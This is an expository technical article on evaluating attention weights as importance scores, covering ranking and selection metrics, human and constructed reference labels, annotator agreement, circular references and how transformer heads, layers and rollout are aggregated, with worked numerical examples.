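# Evaluating attention weights as predictions of importance: ranking metrics, thresholds and calibration

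## Attention weights and the question of what they predict

Attention is a component of many neural networks that condenses an input into one summary by taking a weighted average of its parts. These parts, or *elements*, may be the words of a sentence, the patches of an image or the cells in a tissue sample. The network computes the weights separately for each input, and some elements can count much more than others. The weights are easy to read from a trained model and display as a heat map. Researchers have long presented these maps as explanations, assuming that the elements with the largest weights mattered most to the prediction.

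Treating attention weights as a measure of importance amounts to predicting which elements are important. Evaluators can check this prediction against an independent account of importance, using the same tools that grade a spam filter or a medical test. They first have to decide what a weight is supposed to predict, which published evaluations often leave vague.

### From logits to a prediction

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced attention in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* to remove a bottleneck in machine translation. Many earlier neural translators encoded the whole source sentence, however long, as a single fixed-length vector. The new model kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted average of them for each word of the translation.

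A classifier needs only one such average per input, which makes it the easier case to follow. Take a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and give it the review "the acting is superb but plot feels thin and slow". An encoder turns each of the ten words into a vector, vᵢ for word i. A small scoring function, which the network learns along with everything else, maps each vector to a single number eᵢ, the logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax then converts logits into weights:

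aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1. The network multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results, z = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. A final layer computes the prediction from z. The name for the whole procedure is attention pooling. Suppose the model produces these numbers (invented to keep the arithmetic simple):

| Word | Logit | exp(logit) | Weight |
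|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 2.71 | 15 | 0.30 |
| acting | 2.30 | 10 | 0.20 |
| thin | 1.95 | 7 | 0.14 |
| slow | 1.61 | 5 | 0.10 |
| plot | 1.39 | 4 | 0.08 |
| but | 1.10 | 3 | 0.06 |
| feels | 0.92 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.41 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| is | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| and | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |

The exponentials add up to 50, so "superb" gets a weight of 15/50, or 0.30. Adding the same constant to all ten logits would not change the weights, because it multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor. A weight therefore depends on how a word's logit compares with the others. If the review contained one more word with the same logit as "superb", the total would rise to 65 and the weight of "superb" would drop to 0.23, although its own logit would be unchanged.

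*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) extends attention weighting to bags of instances, such as a tissue slide cut into patches where only the whole slide has a diagnosis. The weights sum to 1 so that the summary of a bag does not depend on the number of patches in it.

### Why a large weight looks like importance

It is tempting to read attention weights as measures of importance because everything the final layer receives has gone through the weighted average, and a vector with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to it. Bahdanau and colleagues already wrote that a weight "reflects the importance" of a source word's vector for the next word of the translation. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) calls the weights "a direct indication" of what the model finds most important, but notes that researchers disagree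 about whether this amounts to explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, whose title started a dispute that is still not fully settled, print the heat map of a negative film review and remark how tempting it is to conclude that the word "waste" caused the model's prediction. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still presents the weights on the sentences of a court case as a useful, if partial, explanation, and supports this by removing the most heavily weighted sentences to see how the predictions change.

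That last check is necessary because importance does not follow from the arithmetic. Let the final layer be a simple linear one with coefficients w, so that the model's score is f = w·z and a score above zero means "positive review". Then

f = Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ = w·vᵢ.

Each word contributes the product of its attention weight and cᵢ to the score, but the heat map shows only the weight. Suppose cᵢ is 0.5 for "superb" and −2 for "slow". Their contributions are 0.15 and −0.20, so "slow" has a third of the weight of "superb" but moves the score further, and in the opposite direction. If cᵢ is 0 for "acting", that word adds nothing to the score despite its weight of 0.20.

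When a word is deleted, the softmax also redistributes its weight among the remaining words. If their vectors and logits stay the same, the score falls by aᵢ(cᵢ − f)/(1 − aᵢ), so deleting a heavily weighted word has no effect when its cᵢ equals f. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) derived similar exact expressions for a text classifier with one layer of several attention heads (parallel sets of weights). Their formula for the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in a word, includes the difference between the word's vector and the average vector. They also point out that a word with a positive weight can have a negative influence, or none if the final layer cancels its vector. Their model is much smaller than those used in practice, and they warn that the formulas may not carry over to deeper models. Even so, their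 counterexample is enough to show that the softmax alone cannot guarantee that a word's weight matches its effect, even in a larger model.

The effect of an attention weight depends partly on the length of the vector it multiplies. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured these lengths on 992 Wikipedia passages in BERT, a widely used language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Within a head, the length typically varied by about 22% around its mean. For the separator token, a marker that BERT's input format places after each paragraph, larger weights tended to multiply shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Earlier analysts had seen very large weights on these separators, but most of that weight multiplied short vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so vector length does not systematically offset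 their weights. Vector length concerns what one head adds to one layer rather than the effect on the prediction, but it shows that the weights alone can mislead badly about certain kinds of token.

A second gap arises in the encoder. The weight on position 8 of the review is a weight on the encoder's vector at that position, which may contain much more than the word "thin". Bahdanau and colleagues designed their encoder so that each vector carries information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the surrounding words. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) suspect that this mixing is a main reason why attention weights so often fail as explanations of the input.

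*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention weights with word alignments from a conventional alignment program. In five of six translation directions, the source word with the largest weight was the aligned word 72.5% to 78.0% of the time. For German to English the figure was 14.9%, although the translations were good. In the printed example, every weight appeared to be one position off. The neighbouring word's vector may have held the needed information, but the paper does not explain the mismatch, which also occurred under other data conditions.

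### Plausible and faithful explanations

So far "important" has meant important to the model, but many evaluations measure whether the highlighted words are the ones a person would have highlighted. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

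An explanation can look plausible without being faithful to the model, and the reverse is also possible. A heat map of the review that is dark on "superb", "thin" and "slow" looks right to almost any reader. But if most training reviews containing the word "plot" were negative, and the model had learned this shortcut, a map with "plot" as its darkest word would be faithful even though it looked silly, and it is the one an engineer would want to see. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that reads well but has little to do with how the model works, and they call this possibly the worst outcome.

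Neither people's approval of an explanation nor their success in using it can show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights would help people make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would signal a wrong answer, but they reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that no test of faithfulness should rely on human judgement, including human-provided labels.

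DeYoung and colleagues apply the distinction in ERASER, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which annotators marked the passages, called rationales, that support each label. Agreement with the rationales counts as plausibility, while separate measures, which remove words and rerun the model, are intended to measure faithfulness. The two can conflict. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) reports a tension between agreement with human annotation and one standard measure of faithfulness for highlights that consist of pairs of text spans.

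Which property a metric measures depends on the reference that the attention weights are compared with, not on the metric's formula. Even a high score against human rationales measures only plausibility.

### A ranking, a selection or a quantity

The weight itself is also ambiguous. Some people draw much stronger conclusions than others when they see 0.30 on "superb" and 0.20 on "acting".

The weakest prediction to read from attention weights is a *ranking*, for example that "superb" mattered more than "acting", which mattered more than "thin". A ranking can be evaluated with a metric such as AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn important element ranks above a randomly drawn unimportant one. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) used AUROC to compare three attention-based scores with experts' rationales, and most configurations scored only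 modestly above 0.5, the value expected from a random order.

Attention weights can also be read as a *selection*, which divides the words into those the decision depended on and those it did not. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), for example, takes the tokens with the highest attention as the model's "rationale". Someone has to choose the cutoff, and the metrics for this reading, such as F1 or the overlap between two sets of words, measure only the resulting set, not the order of the words within it.

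The most ambitious reading treats the weight as a *quantity*, because the number 0.30 itself has to be right. It may stand for a probability (there is a 30% chance that "superb" is important) or for a share (30% of what mattered lies in "superb"). Bahdanau and colleagues defined their weights as probabilities that one word is the translation of another, then spoke of importance in the next paragraph. Ilse and colleagues were more careful and called the weights a proxy for the scores that a classifier of single instances would give. Testing this reading requires either checking calibration, which compares the numbers with observed frequencies, or measuring how much of the total weight falls on important elements.

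Doubling every logit in the table affects these readings differently. The order of the words stays the same, so any ranking metric gives the same result as before. The weight of "superb" rises from 0.30 to 0.52, which is a big change if the weight is read as a probability. A selection may change, depending on its rule. The three heaviest words stay the same, but the set of words with a weight of at least 0.10 shrinks from four to three because the weight of "slow" falls to 0.06.

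Published results also differ depending on the metric. *Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a small network, ExpNet, to predict human rationales from attention patterns. ExpNet beats thirteen other methods on F1 in all three tasks but does not always come first on AUROC. The translation study scored the same weights both by whether the heaviest word was the aligned one and by the total weight on the aligned words. Czech to English did best on the first measure, with 78.0% against 72.5% for Russian to English, but Russian to English was ahead on the second, with 65.0% against 63.3%. Neither ranking is the correct one, because the two scores measure different things.

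The metric should match how the attention weights are interpreted. ERASER uses separate metrics for models that select words and models that only score them. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) also separates the two, using F1 for binary masks and mean average precision, a ranking metric, for graded scores.

### Importance as a classification problem

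Once a reference and a reading have been chosen, the evaluation is ordinary binary classification. *Is Attention Interpretation?* (Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez, 2022) explains this step for bags of instances. Each element is one case, which the reference labels important or unimportant, and its attention weight is the score meant to predict that label. The model's own task, deciding whether the review is positive, is a different classification problem, and a model can do well at one and badly at the other.

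Suppose an annotator reads the review and marks "superb", "thin" and "slow". Three of the ten words are then important, a *prevalence* of 0.30 (that this equals the weight of "superb" is a coincidence). Now select the two words with the largest weights, "superb" and "acting". Every word falls into one of four groups:

| | Annotator marked it | Annotator did not mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | true positive: superb | false positive: acting |
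| Not selected | false negatives: thin, slow | true negatives: plot, but, feels, the, is, and |

*Precision* is the share of selected words that are important, here 1 of 2, or 0.50. *Recall* is the share of important words that were selected, here 1 of 3, or 0.33. Prevalence is the baseline for precision, because two words chosen at random from the review would have an expected precision of 0.30. The observed 0.50 is better than chance, but two words provide almost no evidence. On a review where the annotator had marked eight of ten words as important, a precision of 0.50 would be worse than chance.

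The one false positive, "acting", counts as an error because the annotator did not mark it. If the model relied on the word, perhaps because reviewers who mention the acting tend to have liked the film, then a reference built from measured effects on the model would label it important, and the same weight of 0.20 would count as a true positive.

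## Choosing the reference: human highlights, constructed labels and substitutes

Whether the word "acting" counts as an error depends on where the labels come from. For text models, most evaluators ask people to mark the important words. Others build artificial inputs whose important elements they know in advance. Researchers who can do neither have used substitutes, such as the output of another program. The source of the labels also affects what a high score means and how high a method can realistically score.

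### Human rationales

A human rationale records the words a person points to when asked to justify a label, so it depends heavily on how the question is asked. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to classify about 20,000 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. When a majority chose one of the first two classes, workers also highlighted the parts of the post that could justify it. They highlighted an average of about 5.5 tokens per post, and posts have about 23. Workers sometimes highlighted posts they had not classified. Normal posts have no highlights, so they cannot be used to test whether important words outrank unimportant ones.

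In ERASER's collection of sentence pairs, annotators who judged a pair "neutral" could only highlight words in the second sentence. In these pairs, every word in the first sentence therefore counts as unimportant, regardless of how the model uses it. In several other ERASER datasets, annotators marked whole sentences, so even "the" and "of" count as important in a marked sentence, and attention that concentrates on a few informative words has poor recall.

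A more common problem is that rationales are incomplete. DeYoung and colleagues took most of ERASER's rationales from existing datasets, and warn that these are generally sufficient to support the label but not necessarily comprehensive. An annotator justifying a negative label for the example review can stop after marking "thin". "Slow" is just as good a reason, but if the annotator leaves it unmarked, any attention on it counts as a false positive.

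To get a better reference, DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark all the evidence in part of the data. Two fluent English speakers marked 200 film reviews, taking about five minutes on each. Four medical professionals marked 125 reports of clinical trials, at 31 minutes and $13 per report. The share of marked text was 19.10% in the exhaustively annotated validation reviews, compared with 7.45% in the ordinary validation set. For the clinical trials, the shares were 4.47% and 1.38%. These comparisons are not exact because the exhaustive sets contain fewer documents, but the gaps are large.

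Suppose the film review figures hold for the same documents, and that a method selects exactly the 19.10% of words that an exhaustive annotator would mark. If the original rationales are a subset of these words, the method has a recall of 1 against them but a precision of only 7.45/19.10, or 0.39. Its F1 is therefore 0.56, although it made no mistakes. Ranking metrics are much less affected. If the originally marked words are scattered at random among the important ones, a method that ranks all important words first still gets an AUROC of 0.94, because most of the unmarked words are unimportant. Low precision against a sufficient rationale is therefore weak evidence against attention.

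### How closely annotators agree

Two people who follow the same instructions will still highlight different words. The usual measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*Learning to Explain* reports alphas of 0.84 for SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), 0.64 for CoLA (sentences judged for grammaticality) and 0.46 for HateXplain. The paper suggests that sentiment words such as "excellent" are easy to agree on, while grammatical errors and hate speech leave more room for judgement. That is plausible, but the three alphas do not measure the same thing. The main text describes two people annotating SST-2 and CoLA independently, but the appendix describes them verifying rationales generated by a language model, on 195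 SST-2 examples and 51 CoLA examples. People who check the same proposal will probably agree more than people who start from unmarked text.

The 0.46 comes from Mathew and colleagues. They report it right after describing the majority vote on each post's class, and compare it with other hate speech datasets, so it appears to measure agreement on the classes, not on the highlighted words. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, list the two separately, with 0.42 for the classes and 0.49 for the rationales. For HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Portuguese comments, they report higher agreement on the classes (0.75) than on the rationales (0.62).

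Alpha can be converted into something more useful, the F1 that one annotator would get if graded against another. Let each of them mark a share p of the words. By chance they would disagree on a share 2p(1 − p), so they actually disagree on (1 − α) · 2p(1 − p). Half of these are words that only the first annotator marked. Subtracting that half from p leaves the words both marked, and dividing by p gives

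F1 = p + (1 − p)α.

For HateXplain, p is about 0.23 and the alpha for rationales is 0.49, which gives a second human annotator an F1 of 0.61. With the same p, alphas of 0.84, 0.64 and 0.46 would give 0.88, 0.72 and 0.58. On HateXplain, *Learning to Explain* reports an F1 of 0.293 for random marking, 0.362 for raw attention weights and 0.473 for ExpNet, its trained network. Raw attention therefore gets about a fifth of the way from random marking to a second human annotator, and ExpNet a little over half. These fractions are rough because BERT splits words into smaller tokens, which changes the counts.

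Models can score above 0.61, however. Muscato and colleagues trained models to match their attention to human rationales and reached a token-level F1 of up to 0.68 on HateXplain. A likely reason is that a reference merged from several annotators is easier to predict than any one annotator's highlights, since a majority vote removes many of the highlights that only one person chose.

Merging annotators' highlights also complicates published human scores. For the exhaustively annotated film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compare each of the two annotators with the majority vote and get a mean precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.99. We would expect this pattern if a word needed both votes to count, because then neither annotator could miss a word in the reference. Since each annotator contributed to the reference, the resulting F1 of 0.80 overestimates how well a new annotator would do.

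Evaluators also have to choose a rule for merging different people's highlights. Suppose three people read the example review. The first marks "superb", "thin" and "slow", the second "thin" and "slow", and the third "plot" and "thin". A majority vote keeps two words, "thin" and "slow", while the union keeps all four words that anyone marked. The four words with the largest attention weights are "superb", "acting", "thin" and "slow". Their precision is 0.50 against the majority and 0.75 against the union. But the precision expected by chance is 0.20 for the majority and 0.40 for the union, so the majority result is 2.5 times chance and the union result only about 1.9 times.

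High agreement between annotators does not prove that a reference is good. The annotators of *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate speech dataset in Hindi, Telugu and English, at first agreed 61% to 80% of the time. They redid the work after guidance sessions, and agreement rose. Part of that gain may have come from everyone learning the same convention.

Finally, a rationale is a poor standard for any model if the label it justifies is doubtful. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, a model disagreed with HateXplain's label on 597 of 1,922 test posts, and two reviewers judged the label problematic in 335 of those cases. They looked only at disagreements, so this does not give an error rate for the whole dataset, but if they are right, at least 17% of the test posts have doubtful labels.

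### Labels known by construction

Evaluators who build the inputs themselves don't need annotators. Haab and colleagues generated bags of 250 instances and gave each instance a label, which they hid from the model during training. In one version, the instances are images of handwritten digits and a bag is positive if it contains a 3, so the 3s are the important instances. In another, the instances are cells from breast tumours, and the important ones belong to a cell type associated with dangerous tumours. A third version uses random points in four dimensions. Within positive bags, the attention weights had a mean AUROC of 0.80 on the digits, 0.76 on the cells and 0.75 on the points.

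Even with perfect labels, an AUROC of 1 may be impossible. The important and unimportant points come from two overlapping normal distributions whose centres are two standard deviations apart. The best possible score for a single point is its position along the line between the centres. A random important point then scores higher than a random unimportant one with probability Φ(√2), or 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 0.75 should therefore be compared with 0.92 rather than 1.

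A more serious limitation is that constructed labels describe the task, and a model may solve the task in some other way. A single 3 is enough to make a bag positive, but the positive bags contained about 125 important instances each. A model could put large weights on the 25 clearest 3s and the same small weight on everything else. It could predict every bag correctly and never weight a wrong digit above a 3. But only a fifth of the important instances would rank above the unimportant ones, and the rest would tie with them, so the AUROC would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.

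A model also doesn't need selective attention. If the encoder marks each 3 in its vector, a plain average over the bag can reveal that some were present, even though its uniform weights have an AUROC of 0.50. Haab and colleagues found models with nearly uniform attention over much of the data. On the random points, all models with the best settings classified every validation bag correctly, although their AUROCs varied. A high AUROC against constructed labels therefore shows that the weights locate the elements that define the task, but a low one may mean only that the model solved the task in another way.

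One way to narrow this gap is to plant a shortcut in the training data. An evaluator might add a nonsense word to most of the negative training reviews and none of the positive ones, train the model, and then insert the word into positive reviews. If the predictions flip, the evaluator knows that the model uses the word, and a heat map that gives it little weight is wrong about the model as well as the task. However, success on such a crude cue is weak evidence that a heat map will identify subtler ones.

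For tissue slides, a pathologist's outline of the tumour can provide labels, with patches inside it marked as important and those outside as unimportant. This works best when the model's task is to detect tumour. If the task is to predict a genetic mutation, the outline still shows where the tumour is, but not which visible features indicate the mutation. Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022) note in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* that many benchmarks in this field have no instance labels.

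Some tasks have no natural importance label, even when the evaluator controls the data. Haab and colleagues also built bags that are positive only if they contain both a 3 and a 9, and bags that are positive only if they contain exactly one of the two digits. A bag with 3s and no 9s is negative under the first rule because the 9s are missing, and attention cannot put weight on a missing instance. Under the second rule, the 3s make the bag positive, but adding a 9 would make the same 3s part of the reason for a negative label. Early and colleagues make the more general point that when instances interact, their meaning depends on the rest of the bag.

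Haab and colleagues counted both 3s and 9s as important and all other digits as unimportant, since the others never affect the label. This choice is sensible, but it is a convention. With these labels, the mean AUROC for the "both" task was 0.69 on the digits and 0.59 on the points, well below the values for the simple task. We cannot tell from the labels alone whether the attention weights were worse or the convention fits this task less well.

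Two reasonable references can disagree when a bag contains redundant instances. Early and colleagues point out that removing a key instance may not change the model's prediction if the bag contains others like it. In a bag with 125 instances of the digit 3, the constructed labels mark all of them as important, while a reference based on deleting one instance at a time might mark none.

### When a substitute stands in for the labels

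The word alignment program in the translation study was a substitute of this kind. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) used both human labels and a substitute, so its results show how much can go wrong when a substitute is used. It appeared online in January 2025 but cites nothing newer than 2020, so the work is probably several years older.

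The task is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Two men on bicycles competing in a race" entails "People are riding bikes". The model reads both sentences with the same recurrent network, which processes each sentence word by word and updates a summary as it goes. It then compares each word's vector with the summary of the other sentence, and a softmax turns these similarities into attention weights. Nguyen and colleagues evaluated the weights on the entailment pairs in the e-SNLI test set. The test set has about 3,000 pairs per class, and annotators had highlighted about 18% of the words.

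Their substitute is a heuristic that needs no annotators. For each word, it adds up the similarity between the word's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and the embeddings of the content words in the other sentence. It then rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1. The idea is that the important words in an entailment pair are those with a close match in the other sentence. Identical words are the closest possible match, so this conflicts with the e-SNLI instructions, which told annotators to focus on non-obvious words and not on those repeated identically in both sentences.

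The heuristic gives a number for each word, but AUROC needs a yes or no. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had to cut it, and they tried a range of cuts. For each one they computed the AUROC of the attention weights and, for comparison, of the human highlights:

| Words above this value count as important | AUROC of human highlights | AUROC of attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
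| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The attention weights are the same in every row, yet their AUROC ranges from 0.34, clearly worse than chance, to 0.57, slightly better. An evaluator who had picked a single cut could have reported either. The row for 0.4 is useless as a test of attention, because people's own highlights, in the human column, also score below chance at that cut. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a low cut labels many words that people did not highlight. These extra labels could pull an AUROC down towards 0.5, but to push it as low as 0.38 they would have to fall systematically on the wrong words, and Nguyen and colleagues do not explain why that happens.

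From 0.5 upwards the results are more stable, and human highlights score higher than attention throughout, but never above 0.65. Highlights are binary, which lowers their AUROC somewhat compared with a graded score. Even so, a method that reproduced human judgement exactly would look mediocre on this reference. The heuristic and the highlights correlate at only 0.52 over the whole test set. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the heuristic is a good baseline for measuring plausibility and could replace annotations where none exist. The table supports a weaker conclusion. The heuristic can expose attention that falls mostly on articles and punctuation, as their model's did, but it agrees too weakly with human judgement to rank two decent methods.

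Their finding that attention is not very plausible does not depend on the heuristic, since they also compared the weights directly with the human highlights and found a poor match. The finding does not settle whether attention is faithful. Some words in the dataset are known to hint at the label. For example, animal and outdoor words occur much more often in entailment pairs. If a model relied on these words and its attention faithfully showed this, the attention would score badly against both the heuristic and the human highlights.

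### Circular references

The heuristic has another weakness. It measures the similarity of word embeddings, and the model computes its attention from the similarity of vectors built on the same kind of embeddings. The two could agree for that reason and not because attention reflects importance. This doesn't undermine the result here, because agreement was low, but an attention score of 0.90 would have been hard to interpret.

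In the extreme case, the labels come from the scores being evaluated. If we label the three most heavily weighted words of each review as important and then evaluate the attention weights against these labels, the AUROC is exactly 1 for any model, trained or not. Milder forms of this circularity are easy to miss.

In *From Sparsity to Simplicity*, Ren, Collins and colleagues (2026) examined whether the image model A-ViT keeps informative patches. A-ViT processes all patches in its early layers and gradually drops some of them. As labels, they used the model's own record of which patches were still active in a layer. As scores, they used a map of how strongly each patch influences the others in that layer, based on attention or, in models without attention, on gradients. The area under the precision-recall curve was higher than for random selection in the deeper layers, and they conclude that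 the model preserves informative patches.

This comparison is partly circular, because the rule for dropping patches and the influence map both come from inside the network and no outside evidence establishes which patches matter. The two are different computations and could have disagreed, so their agreement is evidence that two internal signals are consistent, which is useful for a paper about making networks faster. It cannot show that either signal identifies the patches the classification depends on. If the map is computed with the dropped patches already removed, part of the agreement is automatic, because those patches cannot influence anything.

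A similar concern applies to *Learning to Explain*, where ExpNet learned partly from rationales written by a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the test rationales for SST-2 and CoLA also began as that model's output, as the appendix suggests, ExpNet could have learned how the model tends to choose rationales, whereas the untrained attention methods could not. This cannot fully explain ExpNet's results, because it also had the best F1 on HateXplain, where the rationales come from humans and ExpNet's training data came from the other two tasks.

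A reference can also depend on the method under evaluation. *CHARTER* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that explain a prediction about a tissue slide by first filtering its patches down to a pool of up to 1,024 and then choosing 32. The test is whether the 32 patches reproduce the model's prediction, which can come from either the full slide or the filtered pool. If it comes from the filtered pool, each filter supplies its own reference, and the test may miss any distortion the filter introduced. *CHARTER* compared two filters in 15 settings. Of the 6 settings with a clear result, switching the reference reversed the winner in 4. In the other 9, the difference between the filters was too small or uncertain to identify a winner.

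### Checks before computing a metric

Most of these problems can be found with a little work on the reference alone:

1. Write down what it means for an element to be labelled important, in one sentence that mentions the annotator's instructions or the rule that generated the label. If the sentence does not mention the model, the score will not measure faithfulness unless a separate test shows that the model uses those elements.
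2. Count the share of important elements in each input. Inputs where it is 0 or 1 have nothing to rank, and a method's average can change a lot depending on whether they are left out or given an arbitrary score.
3. Have someone mark all the evidence in a few dozen inputs and compare the result with the existing labels. If the marked share doubles, do not read low precision as a failure of attention.
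4. Grade each annotator against the others, leaving that annotator's own vote out of the reference, and report the result next to the model's score. For constructed labels, do the same with the best detector that the data allow.
5. Read a sample of the inputs together with their labels, including some where the model agrees with the label. Otherwise there is no way to tell whether doubtful labels are concentrated among the model's apparent errors.
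6. Score a rule that knows nothing about the model. About 73% of the highlighted words in the e-SNLI test set are verbs, nouns or adjectives, so simply ranking these above all other words may already do well. Attention has to beat that rule before its score means much.
7. If the labels came from cutting a graded score or merging several annotators, repeat the evaluation with other reasonable cuts and merging rules. A comparison between two methods that changes direction is not a finding.
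8. List everything that went into the labels and everything that went into the scores, including embeddings, training data and the model itself. For anything on both lists, work out how high a score it could produce on its own, for example by running the evaluation on an untrained model with the same embeddings.

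## Turning a transformer's attention into one score per element

The film-review classifier gives each word a single weight, which an evaluator can compare directly with the labels. A transformer, the kind of network behind BERT and today's large language models, produces many more weights. Each layer has several heads that compute weighted averages over the tokens in parallel, and the layer uses these averages to compute a new vector for each token. With a marker at each end, the ten-word review becomes at least twelve tokens, so each of BERT's 144 heads has a matrix of at least 12 × 12 weights, for a total of at least 20,736. The evaluator has to reduce these to ten scores, and different ways of doing this can rank the words in opposite orders.

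### Which row to read

Row i of an attention matrix holds the weights that token i places on all the tokens, and it sums to 1. For a classifier, the obvious row to use is that of the classification token, which BERT's input format places before the text, because the final layer usually computes the prediction from that token's last vector. A model that generates text predicts each new token from the vector at the latest position, so a 20-token answer has 20 rows. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that attributions for such models have to be computed and evaluated across these generation steps.

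Even a shift of one row can matter a great deal. Kobayashi and colleagues extracted word alignments from a German-to-English transformer. When this model is about to write "student", the last word it has read in is "a". Its early layers put most weight on the German word for "a", and its later layers on the German word for "student". The same row can therefore count as the alignment of either word. The table gives the alignment error rate in percent, where 0 is perfect:

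| Word the row stands for | Weights, average over layers | Weights, best layer | Weights times vector length, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word about to be written | 68.4 | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Word just read in | 68.5 | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Compared with two conventional alignment programs, which had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0, the same model's attention can look poor or competitive. The averages over layers don't show this at all.

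The best layers in the table were identified using the labels, which a user would not normally have. Kobayashi and colleagues also tried choosing the layer with the largest weighted vectors, which needs no labels. This method selected the best layer for the word just read in, but for the word about to be written it gave an error rate of 83.0.

### Combining heads and layers

Suppose one of four heads puts 0.70 on "superb" and the other three put 0.02 on it, while all four put 0.25 on "the". Averaging over heads gives 0.19 for "superb" and 0.25 for "the". Taking the maximum gives 0.70 and 0.25, which reverses the order. The maximum keeps a large weight from a specialised head, but it also keeps any large weight that a single head produces for unrelated reasons. The maxima also no longer sum to 1, so they can't be read as shares of the total attention. ExpNet instead learns how to combine the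 heads from human rationales.

The single best head may have scored well by chance. Three important words can occupy 120 sets of places in a ranking of ten, and only one of these sets gives an AUROC of 1. If all 144 heads ranked the words at random, we would expect about one of them to be perfect on this review. Using more reviews makes such luck less likely, but an evaluator who uses labels to pick a head or layer should test it on inputs that weren't used to pick it.

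Transformers also have this problem in their deeper layers, where each vector mixes information from several words. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) used gradients to measure how evenly the input words influence each internal vector in several text classifiers. On a scale from 0 (a single word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence), the averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. The attention weights correlated clearly better with the importance of the internal vectors than with the importance of the words. Sparse attention, which sets many weights to zero, did not solve this. On film reviews, the correlation with word importance fell as attention became sparser. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth for importance.

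### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. A transformer layer adds the output of its attention to the vector that was already there. This shortcut, the residual connection, lets each token keep much of its earlier vector. Rollout represents it with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If Wₗ is the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over heads, then

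Aₗ = 0.5Wₗ + 0.5I and R = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁,

where L is the number of layers. Each entry of R multiplies the weights along every path from an input token to a position in the last layer, and adds up the products.

Take two layers and three tokens: the classification token, "thin" and "plot". Each triple below lists the weights on these tokens in that order (the numbers are invented):

| Row in layer 1 | W₁ | A₁ |
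|---|---|---|
| Classification token | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| thin | 0.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 1.0, 0.0 |
| plot | 0.0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 |

In layer 2, let the classification token's row be (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), which becomes (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) after adding the identity term. We only need this row of the second matrix. Multiplying it by A₁ gives

0.6 × (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) + 0.1 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 0.4, 0.6) = (0.48, 0.28, 0.24).

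The raw weights of the last layer are 0.6 for "plot" and 0.2 for "thin". Rollout ranks "thin" slightly higher than "plot", because layer 1 had already mixed a lot of "thin" into the vector at "plot".

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the change in the prediction. Over 2,000 sentences, the mean rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights. The first layer's raw weights reached 0.69, so most of the gain did not require rollout. For a sentiment model, they compared the scores with gradients on 100 sentences, and the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the last layer's raw weights.

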